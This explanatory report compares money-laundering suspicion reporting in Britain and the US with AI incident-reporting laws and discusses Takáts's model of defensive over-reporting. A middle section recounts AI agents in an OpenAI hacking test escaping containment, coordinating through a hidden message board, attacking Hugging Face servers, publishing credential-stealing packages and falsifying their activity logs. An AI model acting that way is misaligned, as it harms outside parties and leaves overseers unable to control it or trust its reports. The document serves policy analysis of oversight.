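# What suspicious activity reporting regimes teach about internal incident reporting for AI systems

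## How does a suspicious activity report get made, and who is responsible for it?

Money launderers make criminal proceeds look like honest income, and most need a bank at some point. Police cannot watch every account, so governments require banks and some other businesses, such as casinos and accountancy firms, to look for signs of laundering. When one of these businesses suspects that money comes from crime, it sends a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU). The FIU analyses the reports and passes some to investigators. Britain's FIU is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA). The American FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

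The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering rules for most of the world. In its Recommendation 20, it asks countries to require financial institutions by law to report promptly to the FIU when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing. Each country decides which people inside the institution must do what. Countries usually provide for a designated officer, a named person who receives staff suspicions and decides whether to report them outside the firm. In Britain this is the nominated officer or money laundering reporting officer, and in the United States the Bank Secrecy Act officer. Under the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, a compliance officer sends the firm's reports to the FIU, while a compliance manager on the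 firm's management body is responsible for its controls as a whole.

People who work on AI governance look to this arrangement because the staff of an AI company, like the staff of a bank, see problems before any outsider does. Someone in the company must then decide what to report outside it.

### From the counter to the designated officer

Suppose a café's bank account usually takes in a few hundred pounds a day. One morning £40,000 arrives from a company abroad, and the owner asks a clerk to send it on to a third country that afternoon. The clerk finds this odd. In a larger bank, or with an online payment, software might flag it first. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators, lists both routes as ordinary starting points, along with police inquiries and other referrals. Four more stages follow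 the alert: managing alerts, deciding whether to report, writing and filing the report, and continuing to monitor the customer. The FFIEC warns that a breakdown at any one stage can damage the reporting as a whole.

Launderers plan around detection software. Jacob Gross owned a group of car-repair companies in London whose card-payment accounts took in £1.6 million from unlawful sales of medicines. He told his jury that he had opened several accounts to avoid setting off the algorithms that look for laundering, according to the Court of Appeal in *Jacob Gross v R* (2024). Counter staff therefore still matter, and British law gives each of them a duty of their own.

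Under section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the clerk commits a crime if four conditions hold together:

- She knows or suspects that another person is engaged in money laundering, or has reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting it.
- The information reached her in the course of business in the "regulated sector", the list of trades that the Act covers.
- She can identify the person or say where the property is, or she believes, or should believe, that the information may help someone else to do so.
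- She does not pass the information on as soon as is practicable.

For that last step, she may report directly to the NCA or make an internal report to the designated officer. Either report fully discharges her duty under section 330, so once she has told the officer about the café, she has met that duty even if the officer then does nothing. An internal report counts only if it goes to someone the employer has nominated to receive such reports, so telling a line manager is not enough unless the line manager holds that role.

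Firms make this option mandatory. The Gambling Commission's *The prevention of money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism*, which is guidance for British casinos, has operators require an internal report from anyone working for them who suspects laundering or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. Many firms' reporting rules cover more than the Act does. The legal publisher LexisNexis advises firms to have staff report suspected fraud, tax evasion, bribery and sanctions breaches the same way.

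The clerk's report triggers a second criminal duty, which falls on the designated officer. Under section 331 of the Act, if information received through an internal report gives the officer knowledge or suspicion of laundering, or reasonable grounds for either, the officer must tell the NCA as soon as is practicable. The officer cannot discharge this duty by passing the matter to the chief executive or the board.

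Regulations of 2017 require the officer to consider each internal report alongside other relevant information the business holds before deciding whether to report it externally. The British tax authority, which supervises some of these businesses, tells its inspectors in *Checking internal reporting and suspicious activity* to confirm that the officer understands this requirement. In the café case, the officer might look at the account's history, the documents the owner gave when opening it, and any earlier internal reports. The bank's mortgage department might also have papers showing that the owner has just sold a flat in Spain, which the clerk could not have known.

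The nominated officer needs authority within the firm as well as good judgment. *The nominated officer*, from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), advises that the officer should be senior enough to enforce a decision when colleagues challenge it. They may do so because someone else in the firm usually earns money from the customer. In November 2025, the industry group that writes guidance for Britain's financial sector opened a consultation on clarifying the officer's responsibilities, according to TLT's *Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) Consultation*.

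### What counts as suspicion

The Act does not define suspicion, and the leading definition comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006). Da Silva's husband managed the coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and submitted the staff time sheets. The prosecution alleged that he claimed wages for three people who did no work, and that the money went into two accounts his wife operated. The jury acquitted her of the fraud but convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while knowing or suspecting where they came from. The trial judge had told the jurors that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would count as suspicion.

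The Court of Appeal thought that direction liable to mislead. It held that to suspect something, a person must see a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true, and that vague unease is not enough. Da Silva's lawyer argued that Parliament must have meant suspicion based on reasonable grounds. The judges called that argument impossible, because the same statute used the phrase "reasonable grounds" elsewhere and omitted it here. They also held that the suspicion did not have to be clear or firmly grounded in specific facts, as it must be in some civil cases. They upheld her conviction because the error in the direction did not make them doubt it.

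Her case arose under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, but the Court of Appeal applied the same description to offences under the 2002 Act in Gross's appeal eighteen years later. Both defendants were accused of taking part in laundering, not failing to report it, but the judges in *Da Silva* noted that sections 330 and 331 also use the word "suspects".

The standard of "more than fanciful" is low. It must be well below even odds, though it is not a percentage. A designated officer who thinks the café owner is probably honest can still, in law, suspect him. But the Court of Appeal allowed that a person might suspect something and then, on further thought, honestly dismiss the suspicion as contrary to the evidence or outweighed by other considerations. In that case, it said, a jury might need careful direction about whether the suspicion was ever settled. The officer who checks and finds the papers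 for the Spanish flat is in roughly that position.

Honestly dismissing a suspicion does not always protect an officer, because sections 330 and 331 also contain the second test, "reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting", which covers people who suspected nothing but should have. The government's explanatory notes, *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Commentary on Sections*, describe this as a negligence test. An officer who dismisses a suspicion after a careless check may therefore still commit the offence.

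The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* softens the negligence test for ordinary staff. An employee who did not actually know of or suspect money laundering has a defence if her employer never gave her the training that the government specifies. The designated officer has no such defence under section 331. Both can plead a reasonable excuse, and a court must consider whether they followed relevant Treasury-approved guidance. Outside the regulated sector, a designated officer who receives a disclosure must report under section 332 only on actual knowledge or suspicion, so failing to notice what a competent person would have noticed is not a crime.

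Failure to disclose under section 330 carries up to five years in prison, though prosecutions have been rare. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) described new Crown Prosecution Service guidance that allows prosecutors to charge a person with the offence even if they cannot show that anyone laundered money or planned to. The law firm thought more charges might follow.

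### The American duty falls on the bank

The American statute, *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318* on govinfo, lets the Treasury Secretary require reports of suspicious transactions from any financial institution and from its directors, officers, employees and agents. The Treasury could therefore build something like the British system. But its rule for banks, *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, puts the duty on the institution. The rule opens with "Every bank shall file" and gives individual employees no filing duty of their own.

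So a clerk in Ohio who ignores the café payment has probably broken her employer's policy, but she has not committed an American equivalent of the section 330 offence, because the duty to file falls on the bank. American authorities can still penalise individual officers in serious cases.

The rule is also more specific than the British one about what to report. It covers completed or attempted transactions that involve at least $5,000, alone or combined with others, if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that one of three descriptions fits. First, the funds may come from illegal activity, or the customer may be trying to disguise that they do. Second, the customer may have arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules, for instance by splitting a large cash deposit into small ones. Third, the transaction may have no apparent lawful purpose or be out of character for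 the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. The third description doesn't require the bank to have a particular crime in mind, so the café payment would qualify just for being unusual, unless the bank learned about the Spanish flat. Section 330 of the British law sets no minimum sum, but the person must suspect laundering or have grounds to suspect it.

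British law also sets no fixed number of days for reporting, only "as soon as is practicable", while an American bank has 30 calendar days from the day it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must always file within 60 days. If the scheme is still in progress, the bank must telephone law enforcement immediately as well as file the report. Banks may also voluntarily report activity below the threshold.

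American law requires a bank to designate an officer to make this system work, but the officer does not have a personal duty to report like the British one. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN proposes program rule to fundamentally reform BSA/AML compliance* lists the officer as one of the four "pillars" of a bank's programme, beside internal policies and controls, staff training and independent audit. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that a new programme rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would require the officer to be located in the United States and accessible to regulators. In July the Federal Reserve proposed to align its own requirements with that rule. Both were still proposals when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) came out in late October.

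The British and American systems encourage different habits in deciding whether to report. A British clerk in doubt has good reason to make the internal report, since it takes a few minutes and ends her own exposure. The designated officer must then either resolve the doubt or report to the NCA. In an American bank, the decision is a corporate one and can leave little record. The law on filing is detailed, but FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor its regulations require a bank to document a decision not to file, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. Many banks will write the reason down anyway, because an examiner may ask about it later.

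### Protection for the people who report

A report may be wrong, and if the café owner learns of it, he might want to sue the bank for defamation or breach of confidentiality. Without a safe harbour, a legal protection for those who report, the bank would face a risk whether or not it reported him.

Britain deals with the two complaints separately. Section 337 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* lifts legal duties, such as confidentiality, that would otherwise stop a person from disclosing what he learned at work. The exemption covers people outside the regulated sector who volunteer information about laundering. Section 338, which governs disclosures by someone about to handle suspect property, has a similar clause and adds that a disclosure made in good faith creates no civil liability. Better Regulation's *Exemption from civil liability for money-laundering disclosures* (2015) dates that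 addition to June 2015.

The American safe harbour is broader as written. An institution that reports, and any director, officer, employee or agent who makes the report, is not liable "to any person" under federal law, state law or contract, either for the disclosure or for failing to tell the customer about it. The clause does not mention good faith, but Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision* notes that some courts have read in that requirement, and Money Laundering News' *Just how safe is the SAR safe harbor provision* (2018) describes federal courts as divided over how far the protection extends. A bank that reports without any honest basis might therefore not be protected in some courts.

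The statute on govinfo sets one undisputed limit on the safe harbour, which gives no immunity against a civil or criminal action by the government. It protects against claims by customers and other private parties, who are mostly the people a bank has to worry about when it reports on the café owner's money.

### Asking before paying

The reports described so far only give the state information about something suspicious. Britain also has a second kind, in which the reporter asks the state for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The Law Commission (2019), which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls the first kind "required" disclosures and the second "authorised" disclosures. If the bank suspects the £40,000 is criminal and sends it abroad as the owner asks, the bank may itself be committing a laundering offence. It can avoid this by making an authorised disclosure and obtaining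 consent before it sends the money.

Under section 338, a person should normally make the disclosure before the act. They may also make it during the act if they became suspicious only after the act had begun, or afterwards if they had a reasonable excuse for the delay. In either of these later cases, they must disclose on their own initiative and as soon as practicable.

The bank must then wait for a period set by section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. The authorities have seven working days to respond, counted from the first working day after the disclosure, and if they don't respond in that time, the bank is treated as having their consent. If they refuse within that time, a "moratorium" of 31 calendar days begins on the day of the refusal, during which investigators can seek a court order over the money. If the moratorium ends without an order, the bank may pay.

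If a bank discloses on Monday 2 March 2026, the seven working days run from Tuesday 3 March to Wednesday 11 March. If the bank has heard nothing by the end of that Wednesday, it may send the money on Thursday. If the NCA refuses on the Wednesday, the moratorium runs to 10 April, and the earliest the bank may pay is 11 April. Under amendments Parliament passed in 2017, a court can extend the moratorium.

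Inside the firm, the clerk asks the designated officer for consent to make the payment. Section 336 forbids the officer to give it until the NCA has agreed, the seven days have passed without a reply, or the NCA has refused and the moratorium has ended. An officer who consents sooner, knowing or suspecting that the payment is a prohibited act, commits a crime that also carries up to five years in prison.

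The customer cannot use the money, and the bank may not explain why, since telling him about the report could amount to the offence of tipping off. He has little recourse during the notice and moratorium periods. *Money laundering*, a summary for banks of a Court of Appeal ruling, reports that judges should not intervene in those periods when a bank has frozen an account on suspicion and asked for consent. However, New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007) reports an earlier ruling that the agency then receiving the requests must not withhold consent without good reason, and must keep each refusal under review and give consent once the reason has gone.

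The American rule for banks has no equivalent to this. A bank can refuse a payment, but it does not have to ask FinCEN before making one, and it may file its report a month after the money has left.

### When the report reaches the FIU

LexisNexis explains that trained financial investigation officers at the NCA receive the reports for further work, and that the agency may pass intelligence from them to other law enforcement bodies. In the United States, the statute requires the Treasury to designate, as far as practicable, a single agency to receive the reports. That agency must refer them to any appropriate law enforcement or supervisory body, or to an intelligence agency for work against international terrorism. In both countries, a report about the café might not lead anyone to open a case.

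The eCFR rule requires an American bank to keep a copy of each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years, and to hand over the documents when FinCEN, a law enforcement agency or a bank supervisor asks. An investigator interested in a report can therefore ask the bank for the account records the clerk saw.

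## What must AI developers report today?

Banks report on suspicion, often before anyone knows whether a crime has taken place. Most laws on AI developers require a report only after a model has hurt someone or done something on a statutory list. As of December 2026, two such laws are in force, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

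The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the White House opposes state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and European rules. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether the government will use that order against these three laws. For now, developers have to plan for all three.

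### California: 15 days from discovery

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The statute, which an archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

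- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who holds them can run the model.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

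A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

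An amendment narrowed certain categories in the bill to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The Act's whistleblower chapter still uses a wider definition, under which an intrusion into the weights also counts if it damages property, but that definition does not govern what the company must report.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

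The Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that SB 53 does not authorize the office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. An American bank, by contrast, must hand over the documents behind a suspicious activity report when FinCEN asks for them.

The penalty clause lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report to the state, though they face no civil penalty under this clause if they don't.

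Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before it causes harm. But the Institute for Law & AI sees an obvious weakness, which is that developers summarise only the assessments they decide to carry out, so a company that investigates less has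 less to report.

### New York and Illinois: 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and their reporting rules differ mainly in the deadline.

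The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the duty arises only once an incident has definitely taken place.

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a monitoring system flags an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, because it seems to have hidden some of its activity. By noon on Wednesday 3 March the engineers know enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's lawyers argue over whether the incident meets the definition until Friday 12 March, when they agree that it does. New York's deadline had already passed at noon on Saturday 6 March. California's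 deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident, and SB 53 does not define discovery. The company could say that it discovered the incident when the lawyers agreed, which would make the deadline 27 March. The attorney general could reply that it discovered the incident on 3 March, which would make the deadline 18 March.

New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises state-chartered banks, including their controls against money laundering, but those banks send their suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. The new office can write rules, and the amending bill allows it to consider requiring more information after an incident. It could therefore fill some of the gaps that California's short form leaves.

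Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. KPMG's comparison shows that the law has the same definition of a critical safety incident and the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits as New York's. The 72-hour reports go to both the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of each large developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, interprets the audit as checking whether the company followed the required procedures for its safety framework and its published reports on new models, not whether the models are safe.

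### The European Union: a legal duty and a voluntary timetable

The EU's AI Act covers more models because its strictest tier generally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also add or exempt particular models. Article 55 requires companies in this tier to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". METR notes that this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

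A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so a single death is enough.

"Without undue delay" is vague, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. METR lists the code's deadlines as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within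 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures, far more than California requires. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way.

Under the Act, a company that breaches this duty can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

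| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A finding, or facts supporting reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | A critical safety incident | A serious incident |
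| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
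| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must keep it confidential but may share it with some foreign regulators |
| Must a named person decide? | No | No; named contacts only receive official inquiries | No such role in the KPMG or METR comparison | No; the code has the company assign responsibility for risk |

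The last row shows a clear difference from anti-money-laundering law. Britain can imprison a designated officer who fails to report a suspicion. In the United States, the duty to file falls on the bank itself, but the bank must still appoint an officer. New York's AI statute comes closest to requiring such an officer, since a large developer must give the state the names of three contacts. Their job under the statute is to answer the state's questions, and someone else in the company may decide whether to report.

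### Harm, event and suspicion

The triggers in these laws fall into three groups. A harm trigger applies after someone suffers injury or loss. An event trigger applies when a listed event occurs, even if it harms nobody. A suspicion trigger applies when a person thinks something may be wrong but cannot yet prove it.

Three of the four American categories apply only when harm has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI observes that SB 53 would often require no report if a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in California and nobody was injured. A company that has signed the EU code would have five days to report the same theft, because the code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The other incidents on the EU list are mostly harms.

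The fourth American category, deception by a model, is an event trigger that also requires a judgement. An engineer can establish that a model falsified a log, but two honest experts could disagree about whether the falsified log demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's "reasonable belief" standard changes only how sure the company must be, which does not make it a suspicion trigger. The company must still believe that one of the four listed incidents has already occurred, and three of those require harm. Belief is also ordinarily firmer than suspicion, which in Britain requires only a possibility that is "more than fanciful".

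To find a real suspicion trigger, one has to look to financial regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of 19 countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. South Korea's 2026 guidelines for its financial sector ask firms to report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or "may occur". A worry is enough to prompt a report, and the firm does not first have to judge how serious it is. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no penalty, and apply to financial companies that use AI, not to model developers. Korea's main AI statute does bind developers but has no channel for reporting serious incidents.

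Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has gone further in joining the two fields by extending its existing suspicious activity regime to AI. It tells reporting firms to file when a suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes, whether in a customer's conduct or in the firm's own dealings.

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no reporting duty of their own, and none has a binding duty to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU code defines near misses, but a developer has to report one only if it has reasonable grounds to think the event materially undermines its safety case for the model. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

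Legislators have a decent reason for preferring harms and events, since a court can check whether someone died or whether model weights left the developer's control, and a company can train its staff to recognise both. The Institute for Law & AI wants much broader duties but still recommends basing them mainly on observable events, because a test that depends on a developer's judgement leaves everyone unsure what the law requires. The drawback is that reports come late, or not at all when a dangerous failure happens to injure nobody. California ran into this problem within seven months of SB 53 taking effect.

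### The Hugging Face incident

Between June and July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability gained internet access they were not supposed to have, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 of them found a hidden message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some falsified parts of their activity logs. They were apparently trying to do better on the test.

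OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and gave limited access to outside investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Their report, published in late August, covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the statute, which concerns catastrophic risk and does not cover an ordinary break-in at an AI company's payroll system. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack, after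 escaping the conditions meant to contain them.

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the three harm categories. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require bodily injury, and nothing on the public record suggests that anyone was injured. The catastrophic risk category comes closer, because its list of dangerous conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks. But it also requires a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and no public account describes harm to Hugging Face anywhere near that scale.

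The deception category is harder to dismiss, because agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, although Mission Local describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The incident must also have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's controls. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a raid in pursuit of a test score is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53 the developer is the first to make this judgement, though the Institute for Law & AI thinks a developer cannot make it with confidence.

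It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model chiefly responsible. The law applies to incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Institute found no public data on whether this model exceeded that threshold.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have fallen under SB 1047, his stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't easily tell, because a year without reports could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies withheld reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, and Newsom has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI, which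 had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's law might not have led to a report either. By July nobody doubted that the attack had happened, so a lower standard of certainty would have helped only slightly, in judging whether the attack posed a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI reported the attack to European regulators at the AI Office, but it is less clear whether it had to. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, of the Act's four results, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits, and that property there seems to mean physical objects, none of which the agents damaged. The Commission's guidelines, however, count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples include a model that copies out its own weights, so the guidelines apparently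 cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will follow them when it enforces the Act.

A second difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model mainly responsible. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's role.

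OpenAI did not report every incident. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The company did not tell the AI Office about those packages, according to the Institute, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

A suspicion trigger could have required a report earlier. If OpenAI had had a designated officer with the kind of duty that a British bank's officer has, the irregular activity in May could have been enough for a report, provided that someone passed it on and the officer saw a more than fanciful chance that the agents were evading their controls. The authorities might then have had a warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might also have received it among a great many reports of odd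 behaviour that came to nothing, since such behaviour is common at a company running thousands of agents. Which is more likely depends partly on how people at OpenAI interpreted the activity at the time. METR and Redwood had agreed, at the company's request, not to examine how well it investigated the problem, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still "an open question".

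## Does fear of punishment produce too many reports?

Banks have had to report suspicious activity for decades, and their experience offers some evidence on whether requiring reports based on suspicion produces useful warnings or mostly noise. A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a launderer but pays nothing if it reports an honest customer. The American system has wrongly flagged people including Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

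Uneven penalties give banks a reason for defensive reporting, which means filing mainly to avoid blame. If enough banks do it, investigators may miss the few useful reports among the useless ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents an economic model of this risk. The model had circulated in a working paper since 2006, and later studies of over-reporting in Italy and the Netherlands all respond to it.

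### A bank with three choices

The model concerns a single transfer, which is either laundering or legitimate. The prior is the probability, before anyone examines the transfer, that it is laundering. The bank can pay a monitoring cost to examine the transfer. It then receives a signal, which is high if the transfer looks like laundering and low if it looks legitimate. The signal's precision is the probability that it is right. At 90% precision, on average, nine in ten laundering transfers give a high signal and nine in ten legitimate transfers give a low one.

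After it sees the signal, the bank decides whether to report. Each report takes a compliance officer time to file, between half an hour and three hours by FinCEN's estimate. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If it finds laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The bank has three options. It can skip monitoring and report nothing, since Takáts assumes that a bank cannot fill in the form for a transfer it hasn't looked at. It can monitor and report only the transfers with high signals, which is selective reporting. Or it can monitor and report every transfer.

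The cheapest option depends on the expected fine for a missed case, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report. A fine of 5,000 with a 10% chance of discovery is an expected fine of 500.

Much of what follows depends on two assumptions. The government learns only whether the bank reported a transfer, not how suspicious it looked to the bank. Nobody can reconstruct how it looked later, so a bank that examined a transfer carefully and saw nothing wrong pays the same fine as one that ignored obvious signs of crime.

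### How large should the fine be?

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, the prior is 1% and the precision is 90%. Then 1,000 of the transfers are laundering. Monitoring gives a high signal for 900 of these and for 9,900 of the 99,000 legitimate transfers, a total of 10,800. A transfer with a high signal therefore has an 8.3% chance of being laundering. The other 89,200 transfers give a low signal, and 100 of them, or about 0.11%, are laundering.

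Suppose filing a report costs 1 and monitoring a transfer costs 2. Monitoring every transfer and reporting those with high signals costs the bank 200,000 for monitoring plus 10,800 for reports. The bank then avoids fines on the 900 laundered transfers it reports, so monitoring is worthwhile only if the expected fine for each is at least 210,800 divided by 900, or about 234. Below that level, the bank would rather skip monitoring and pay the occasional fine.

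The fine can also be too high. A bank that reports selectively still misses 100 launderers among the 89,200 transfers with low signals. It could remove that risk by reporting all of these too, at a cost of 89,200. It will do so once the expected fine for each missed case exceeds 892 (89,200 divided by 100).

In general, write α for the prior, δ for the precision, m for the monitoring cost, c for the filing cost and p for the share of transfers that give a high signal, so that p = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ). Selective reporting is the bank's cheapest option when

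(m + pc) / αδ ≤ expected fine ≤ (1 − p)c / α(1 − δ).

The table gives the bank's average cost per transfer at three levels of the expected fine.

| Expected fine | Not looking | Selective reporting | Reporting everything | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.21 | 3.00 | Doesn't look |
| 500 | 5.00 | 2.61 | 3.00 | Reports high signals |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 3.11 | 3.00 | Reports everything |

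At 1,000 the bank still monitors every transfer, but what it finds no longer affects what it reports. The government learns from a report only that a transfer took place, so the chance that a reported transfer is laundering falls from 8.3% back to the prior of 1%, and investigators are no better informed than if the bank had reported nothing.

If the government matches its effort to the information it has, the formulas imply that in this example it prosecutes about seven and a half times as many laundered transfers when the bank reports selectively as when it reports everything. As the fine goes up, prosecutions rise and then fall back to where they started, a pattern Takáts calls an "information Laffer curve". Society is worse off with a very high fine than with none, because prosecutions are equally low in both cases but with the high fine the bank also spends 3 per transfer without any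 benefit. Takáts concludes that a government unsure of the right level should err towards a low fine.

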